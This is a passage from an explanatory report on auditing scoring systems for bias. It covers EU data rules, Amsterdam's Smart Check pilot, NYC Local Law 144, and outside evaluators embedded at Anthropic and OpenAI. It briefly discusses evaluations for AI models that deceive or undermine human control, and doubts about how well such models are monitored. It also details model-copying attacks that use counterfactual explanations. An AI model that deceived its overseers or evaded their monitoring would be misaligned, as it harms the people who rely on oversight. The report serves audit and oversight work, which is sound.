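*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same conditions, as they stood in the old Article 10(5), into a checklist for hiring systems. The checklist covers whether logs record every time someone opens the data and whether an outsider could use them to verify that the data was deleted. The data must also be used only for its original purpose. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that an employer would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and then used it for something else.

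Most of these conditions only require careful data handling. But the ban on access by other parties and the duty to delete the data both make other requirements harder to meet.

The access ban hinders external audits. To check the lender's figures independently, an auditor would need a file showing each applicant's ethnic origin and the decision they received, but the lender is not allowed to send that file to outsiders or let them open it. The article doesn't define "other parties", so the lender could argue that an auditor who works under contract and follows the lender's instructions isn't one. That argument would be risky, since the ban covers any kind of access. It would also make the auditor look less independent.

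If the lender finds a gap between ethnic groups, the ban also prevents it from giving its developer the data to retrain the model. The lender can share totals, such as 1,520 approvals among 4,000 people, because they don't identify anyone.

When the lender deletes the data as required, it also deletes evidence. Suppose it corrects the gap in March and deletes the data, and a refused applicant brings a discrimination claim in October. Neither side can then recalculate the old approval rates by group, even if the lender keeps its other decision records. The lender should at least save the totals, the test code and the deletion log. A court could then see what the lender found, but couldn't check whether the lender had put people in the right groups.

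It is also unclear when a bias counts as corrected. A lender might delete the data as soon as a revised model does well on old applications, but it would then have to collect the data again to find out whether the correction works on new ones. In Amsterdam, as described below, a correction did not work on new applications.

### Testing without sharing the data

The simplest way around the access ban is for the lender to run the test itself and give the auditor only the totals. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for example, journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned aggregate results.

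This gives exact figures if everyone is honest and careful, but an outsider can't be sure of either. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that the city could in principle have supplied false numbers, though nothing suggested that it had. More immediately, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Some figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. An auditor who watched the lender run the code would reduce the risk of invented figures, but not the risk that the underlying records are wrong.

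Another option is a trusted intermediary that already holds the group data. Holstege and colleagues describe how this worked for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023 DUO decided which students to check for improper claims based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. In 2023 the non-profit Algorithm Audit examined this system using aggregated figures from the national statistics office on students' countries of birth and origin. The audit found that the system put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. By then the system had scored more than 350,000 students. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

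Using an intermediary means the organisation doesn't have to collect sensitive data, and an official source is harder to manipulate than the organisation's own figures. However, the auditor has to accept the categories the office uses. Country of birth isn't the same as ethnic origin, and someone whose grandparents were immigrants may count as having no migration background. A private lender may also find no such office willing to work for it.

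If nobody has the group data, analysts can infer it, for example from surnames and postcodes, but even a modest error rate can affect the result substantially. Suppose analysts misclassify a random 10% of each of the lender's groups. They would then label 5,800 people as group A, of whom 400 really belong to group B, and 4,200 as group B, of whom 600 really belong to group A. The measured approval rates would be 49.2% and 39.7%, giving an impact ratio of 0.81. The lender would appear to meet the four-fifths benchmark, although its true ratio is 0.76.

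Random mistakes like these shrink the measured gap because they mix the two groups together, but other mistakes can widen it. If analysts infer group membership from postcodes, they may overlook members of group B who live in richer areas and are more likely to get a loan. The people they label as group B would then have a lower approval rate than the group as a whole. In the EU, inferring someone's ethnic origin probably also creates special-category data, so the lender would still need to comply with Article 4a.

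Holstege and colleagues tested a method that needs no group data. Their software starts with everyone in one cluster, then repeatedly picks the cluster in which a chosen measure of bias varies most and splits it in two. Finally, it checks on a separate part of the data whether the worst-treated cluster differs from everyone else, which guards against mistaking chance for bias.

In DUO's data, the software found a cluster of students who were more often in vocational education, lived near their parents, and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This matched the official statistics on students with a non-European background. Without those statistics, the researchers could not have confirmed which demographic group the cluster corresponded to. They recommend the method as a starting point for experts to investigate.

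Testing in-house is the most accurate of these methods for a lender that can lawfully collect the data, and an auditor can make it more credible by specifying the test in advance. Inference and clustering are useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but less so for reporting whether a ratio is above or below 0.80.

### When a correction conflicts with an explanation

Once the lender has found the gap, an obvious correction is to lower the cut-off for group B. Suppose the lender keeps the cut-off at 640 for group A and lowers it to 630 for group B, which produces the 80 extra approvals. The impact ratio is now 0.80.

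Suppose two applicants both score 635, and the lender approves the one from group B and refuses the one from group A. If the refused applicant asks why, an honest answer has to mention their group, because a letter that gave only the score and the cut-off would leave out one of the reasons for the refusal. This is especially clear with a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. The applicant would have been approved with five more points, or with the same score as a member of group B.

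If groups A and B are men and women, a letter that includes this reason may be evidence of disparate treatment, which US credit law still prohibits. Lenders have been able to set up special programmes for disadvantaged groups, but Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the CFPB's new rule bans or restricts such programmes if they target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

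EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Holstege and colleagues explain that an organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Separate cut-offs for each group look like direct discrimination, which is usually much harder to justify. If the groups are ethnic, the lender would also need to know every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used two cut-offs, which is hard to reconcile with Article 4a's duty to delete.

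The lender could avoid much of this by asking the developer to change the model instead, for example by removing an input that widens the gap but adds little accuracy. Everyone would then face the same cut-off, and group membership would not be a reason for any individual decision. Some people would score lower because of the change, but their letters would mention only things such as debts and missed payments. The lender could disclose the change in its general notice about how the system works.

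Deleting the group variable from the model is much less effective, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Suppose people in group B have shorter credit histories on average. A model without the group variable would still give many of them low scores, and their letters would cite a short credit history. Every letter could be accurate without mentioning a group, but the gap between the groups would remain. Similarly, DUO's system used no information about migration background, and its effect went unnoticed for more than ten years.

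Ferrara proposes looking for unequal treatment in the explanations of a scoring model's results. The method first calculates how much each input contributed to each person's result. A separate model then predicts people's groups from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the scoring model treats the groups differently, even when their approval rates are equal.

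That conclusion seems too strong for credit. If group B has more debt on average, debt will affect the two groups' scores differently even if the formula treats everyone's debt the same way. The lender would still have to work out whether debt predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect. Ferrara's method also needs group membership to train the guessing model, so it doesn't solve the data problem.

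### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to build a fair system, and published enough for outsiders to see what went wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for staff to investigate for errors or fraud. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to city figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

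The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the system, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

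The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
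| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

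The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't checked. The digital-rights campaigner Hans de Zwart had warned the city that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave particular groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

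In 2023 the city ran a pilot in which the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

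This was partly because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for real applications, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias reversed.

Some of the team wanted another twelve months to improve the model. But its manager admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed it from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate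 when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city was right to stop, since its model was no more accurate than its staff and the city could not explain the new bias. But stopping didn't give applicants a fair process, because they went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but has not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, made this point to the reporters.

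The pilot is a strong argument for testing a corrected system again on live decisions. It also shows how a public notice can become outdated. When the city last edited its Algorithm Register entry, in September 2025, it marked Smart Check as out of use but left in the claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. Those claims predated the pilot, which contradicted them.

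### Whether others can use the results against the organisation

A lender that measures a gap of 12 percentage points creates a record that a regulator or a refused applicant would want. US credit law offers the lender some protection. The CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets out a privilege that prevents government agencies and applicants from obtaining or using the results of a voluntary self-test in cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

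The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants who differ only in race, or surveying real ones. A statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify. If the lender worked out the rates of 50% and 38% from its own files, or guessed each applicant's group from the names in them, the results can probably be used in court. If it surveyed applicants about their ethnic origin, it would have a better claim to keep the answers confidential, but the privilege still wouldn't protect its records of who received a loan.

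If a self-test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must also take appropriate corrective action for the privilege to apply. That can include offering a loan to someone it wrongly refused. The lender can share the results with an outside auditor and keep the privilege. It loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence or discloses them to an applicant, a government agency or the public, even for the sake of transparency.

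The privilege doesn't apply to lawsuits brought only under state law, and a court that has found a violation can use the test results to help decide the penalty. The CFPB's new rule may have narrowed the privilege further, because the test has to be designed to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in the CFPB's view that Act no longer covers disparate impact. A court might decide that a test of approval rates alone doesn't qualify.

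Article 4a contains no similar privilege. The records that it requires would also help an authority find out that a test took place.

All this gives organisations a reason not to test unless they have to. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. But a lender that doesn't test has no early warning of a problem, and a claimant's experts may still be able to calculate the gap in outcomes between groups from its files. In hiring, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions that the Justice Department's opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring.

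## Arranging an external audit

When the lender tests its own decisions and reports an impact ratio of 0.76, a regulator or journalist has to take the lender's word for it. An external audit can provide an independent check. Its usefulness depends on choices made before the auditor calculates anything: what question to ask, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, who draws the sample and what the auditor can publish.

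### The question and the criteria

"Is the scoring model fair?" is too vague for an audit, because the answer can depend on which measure of fairness the auditor picks. An auditor could instead answer "Across all the applications that the lender decided last year, was group B's approval rate at least 80% of group A's?" The lender and the auditor should agree in advance on the question's wording and on what each term means.

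The definitions can decide the result. Suppose 100 refused applicants from group A and 400 from group B had sent in incomplete forms. An auditor might leave them out because the lender never properly assessed them. The approval rates would then be 50.8% for group A (3,000 out of 5,900) and 42.2% for group B (1,520 out of 3,600), and the impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.83. Both ways of counting are defensible. But if the form is harder for people in group B to complete, excluding these applicants hides part of the problem, and a reader who sees only the 0.83 won't know they were excluded.

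Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggests a way to make the questions specific. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes claims about the safety of its system, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them and publishes the results. The proposal is for the most advanced AI models, but it would also suit a lender. An auditor could test a claim such as "Staff review every refusal within ten points of the cut-off" and find it false. However, a company might claim only what it knows it can prove. This lender could make a dozen accurate claims and never mention approval rates, so a regulator or the auditor should be able to add claims.

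### Who selects and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to get the same job next year has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer still hires the auditor.

Some of the best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the New York law, cites a field experiment by Duflo and colleagues on factories in India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat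 some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system.

A single lender can't set up a central fund, but it can copy parts of the idea. Its board, rather than the team that runs the scoring model, could choose the auditor. It could also fix the fee in advance and appoint the auditor for several years, so that the auditor doesn't lose next year's work by reporting an unwelcome result.

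### What access the auditor gets

Auditors can have three broad levels of access. The table shows what each would allow an auditor to establish about the lender.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How the score changes when one detail about an invented applicant changes | Approval rates for real applicants, or whether their files are correct |
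| Access to the model itself | Which inputs the model uses, how it combines them, and unusual cases that black-box tests could miss | How the lender uses the scores, who applies, or whether their files are correct |
| Access to data, documents and staff | Real approval rates, false entries, exceptions made by staff, and why the lender chose 640 | Anything missing from the records, or exactly how the model calculates a score |

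Black-box tests, such as changing only an applicant's postcode, are a good way to find out whether the model reacts to something it shouldn't. But they can't reveal the lender's approval rates, which depend on who applies. The auditor also has to trust that the model being tested is the one the lender uses on its customers.

Access to the model itself removes some of the guesswork. If the model is a points table, the auditor can read it. A large machine-learning model is harder to interpret, but the auditor can at least confirm which inputs it takes and search its workings for odd behaviour. Neither kind of model contains the cut-off of 640, because the lender chose that separately.

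The auditor needs records to find either of the lender's two problems. The approval rates of 50% and 38% come from the file of decisions, and someone has to compare the applicant's credit file with the original payment record to discover that the missed payment is false. Interviews also help, because a loan officer might tell the auditor that staff sometimes approve people who score below 640. The auditor can then check whether they do so equally often for both groups.

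Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the finished product misses many risks of advanced AI. These risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

This level of access is also the hardest to arrange. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data may stop the lender from showing an auditor its applicants' ethnic origins. The lender also can't grant access it doesn't have. In New York, according to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor can usually inspect the vendor's underlying system or training data. A lender that buys a model should therefore write the auditor's access into the purchase contract, because the developer has little reason to agree to it later.

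### Drawing the sample

An auditor who can't get all 10,000 decisions may have to use a sample. The result will be less certain, and the auditor can calculate by how much. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples.

For an impact ratio, the auditor first calculates the standard error (SE) of the ratio's logarithm:

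SE = √[(1 − A's approval rate) ÷ A's approvals + (1 − B's approval rate) ÷ B's approvals]

The interval then runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96 × SE), where e is about 2.718.

With all 10,000 decisions, the standard error (SE) is √(0.50 ÷ 3,000 + 0.62 ÷ 1,520), or about 0.024, so e^(1.96 × SE) is about 1.048. Dividing and multiplying 0.76 by 1.048 gives an interval from about 0.73 to just under 0.80.

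Now suppose the auditor gets 1,000 decisions with the same rates: 300 approvals out of 600 for group A, and 152 out of 400 for group B. The ratio is still 0.76, but the standard error rises to 0.076 and the interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.88, so the auditor can't tell whether the lender's true ratio is above or below 0.80. At these rates, it would take roughly 8,400 decisions to bring the whole interval below 0.80.

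The auditor has every decision, so the ratio for that year is exactly 0.76, with no sampling error. The interval helps in judging whether the lender's way of deciding would still produce a ratio below 0.80 if a slightly different set of people had applied.

A sample is even less informative about rare errors. If the auditor checks 300 random files against the original payment records and finds no false entries, up to about 1% of files could still contain one, which would affect up to about 100 of the lender's 10,000 applicants.

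The formula accounts only for chance, so it works only if the sample is random. If the lender picks the 1,000 files, the auditor can still calculate an interval, but it won't account for how the lender picked them. The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, and check that the list is complete by comparing it with records the lender keeps for other purposes, such as application numbers or loans paid out.

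### What the auditor can publish

The audit contract should set the terms of publication before there are any results. Companies reasonably want to see a draft so that they can correct mistakes and protect applicants' data. The contract can allow this without giving them a right to veto the report.

To interpret a published ratio, readers also need the exact question the audit addressed, the period it covered, the number of decisions, the approval rates and the ratio's uncertainty interval. They should be able to see who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor asked for and didn't get, and whether the company removed anything before publication.

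### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main real-world test of compulsory AI audits. It requires yearly audits of hiring software that report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a job seeker might. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

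| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The study can't show how many employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave the score.

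Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders can't see how they decided. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, or might use it as one minor factor. It might also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. When they and Consumer Reports contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

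The study has other limits. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. They also searched soon after the law took effect. But the main problem would remain even with a larger sample or a later date, because neither would reveal which employers were covered.

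Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.80. The researchers doubted that large gaps are this rare in New York hiring software. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.80. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

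As with a lender's own tests, a bad result could help someone sue. A discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer much more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year. (Whether an audit can also protect an employer in court is a separate matter.)

Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted about 20% of their impact ratios for this reason. Ratios for small groups are imprecise. If the lender had a third group of 200 applicants with an approval rate of 38%, the interval for its ratio to group A would run from about 0.64 to 0.91. But publishing that wide interval would be more informative than publishing nothing, especially since most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

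### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

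The 17 violations were only potential ones, but the difference is still too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. The Cornell study had described the same problem, which the city's reliance on complaints made worse.

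The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), which orders research into how automated employment tools affect employees. Even with both steps, employers can still decide whether the audit law covers them. In August 2026 a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's findings as a key development for employers.

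The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a further state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its March 2026 report had listed a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

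### How an audit can give false assurance

Even a careful audit can mislead people if its criteria are narrow. A 60-year-old job candidate in New York who reads that an employer's software had a "bias audit" may assume that the auditor checked for age bias, although the law doesn't require it. Auditors can reduce this risk by presenting the result with a list of what they didn't check.

A client that auditors depend on may also be able to withhold unfavourable reports. Even honest auditors will then produce a misleading public record, because people will see only the good results. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials and began registering them before they started. A public register of AI audits could work the same way, since people could see which reports never appeared. *Null Compliance* recommends a shared repository with a standard format. It also recommends covering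 any tool that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it.

A company can also submit unrepresentative or false data and explanations that make its system look fairer than it is. An auditor should therefore take records directly from the system that makes the decisions, confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and repeat some tests later without warning. It also helps to keep the test code so that a different auditor can rerun it.

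These safeguards require the company to reveal a lot to the auditor, but it may have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Applicants have a right to privacy, and a lender may have promised its developer that it would protect trade secrets. One compromise is for the auditor to work on the lender's premises and take away only totals. Another is to give a regulator the complete report and publish a shorter one.

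Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. A lender could use one to prove that it scored an applicant with the model the auditor had examined, while keeping the model secret. Such proofs can take a lot of computing power for large models. They also verify only the calculation, so a score based on a wrongly recorded missed payment would still pass.

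### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, began trying a more ambitious form of limited disclosure by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish some of what they learned. These evaluators study whether advanced models are dangerous, but they face the same choices about access, independence and publication as auditors who check whether a lender treats applicants fairly.

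Earlier evaluations gave outsiders much less. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

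On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like" access. Anthropic said that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

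OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, states plainly that its access is not "employee-like". The main terms are:

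- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

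The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious of these limits. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds a problem in it, it can tell the committee but not the public. The ban is partly offset by Transluce's freedom to disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has more time and people. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.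 The condition protects employees' casual remarks but also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might exist only in employees' memories.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators employee-level access. The terms Transluce published support this criticism.

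### Whether METR is independent

A harsher objection is that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

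Gyges is right about the lack of legal authority, and only a government could fix that. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they haven't prevented METR from publishing criticism. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR whether Anthropic had shown that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

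METR published this review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but the reviewers had worked under older terms. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public version couldn't have reached that view and still can't check it, because the examples remain secret.

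Deeper access has made this problem larger. On 5 November METR published two assessments that drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

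In the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a separate report from a second evaluator who has examined the same material would be useful.

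## Deciding what the public, auditors and affected people may see

METR saw evidence inside Anthropic that the company kept out of METR's published assessment. On a smaller scale, the lender must also decide how much of what its auditor saw to show applicants, journalists and regulators. The auditor has seen the model, the approval rates of 50% and 38%, and the file that wrongly records a missed payment.

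Organisations usually give one of four reasons for withholding information: the information is a trade secret, or disclosing it would expose other people's data, let applicants manipulate the system, or make the system less secure. A lender that gives one of these reasons should be able to say which document the reason applies to and who could misuse that document.

### Trade secrets

The developer spent money building its scoring model, and a rival that copied the model would get the benefit for free. Publishing the model would obviously allow this, but explanations can give it away too. Suppose the score comes from a simple formula:

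score = base points + (weight 1 × debt) + (weight 2 × missed payments) + …

A gradient is a type of explanation that shows how much the score changes when each input rises by one unit. In this formula those amounts are the weights, so someone with one gradient and one score can work out the rest of the formula. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of model-copying attacks, credits earlier researchers with showing that gradients are enough to rebuild such linear models exactly.

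More complex models take more work to copy. An attacker can use counterfactual explanations, because each one gives a pair of similar applicants, one approved and one refused. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) sent test cases to neural networks and trained copies on the decisions and counterfactuals they received. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) improved on this method with data on home-equity loans.

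In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) made perfect copies of models built from decision trees, which sort people by a series of thresholds. The attacker starts with an applicant in the middle of the possible range and asks for the nearest one who would get the opposite decision. If an applicant with debts of $20,000 is refused and the nearest approved one owes $16,000, there must be a threshold at $16,000. The attacker splits the range there and repeats the question in each part, stopping when no part contains both approvals and refusals.

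The table shows how often the copies made the same decision as the original.

| Study | Data | Explanations used | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Credit-card defaults | 250 | About 98% |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Credit-card defaults | None, but 4,948 decisions | 88.5% |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Incomes, attacker has similar data | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Incomes, attacker has no such data | 1,000 | 84–86% |
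| *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* | Home-equity loans | 100 | 95% |
| *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* | Home-equity loans | 200 | 96% |
| Khouna and colleagues | Several, including credit | Depends on the model | 100% |

A copy that agreed with the lender's model 98% of the time would differ from it on about 200 of the lender's 10,000 applications, which would be close enough for many commercial purposes. But high agreement is weaker evidence of a good copy if the model gives most applicants the same answer, because even a crude copy will then usually match it.

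These experiments show that copying is possible, but the attackers had advantages that a loan applicant lacks. They could submit as many complete profiles as they liked. Khouna and colleagues also assumed that the attacker always gets the closest possible counterfactual and can confine the search to any range. Even so, the number of questions can grow with the product of the number of thresholds for each input, so a model with three inputs and ten thresholds for each could take about 1,000 questions.

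A refused applicant gets one letter about one real application. In principle, 250 applicants, fewer than 5% of the people this lender refuses, could pool their letters and full credit files. But most letters list a few main reasons rather than a precise counterfactual. The risk is much higher if the lender offers an online tool that lets anyone enter invented details and see what would change the result. Limiting the number of tries would help, though Aïvodji and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread a few hundred queries across several accounts.

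Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish a model's weights or offer unlimited free explanations, but a poor reason to refuse one applicant an explanation of one decision.

### Other people's privacy

A developer trains a scoring model on the records of past borrowers, and an explanation of someone else's refusal can reveal something about them.

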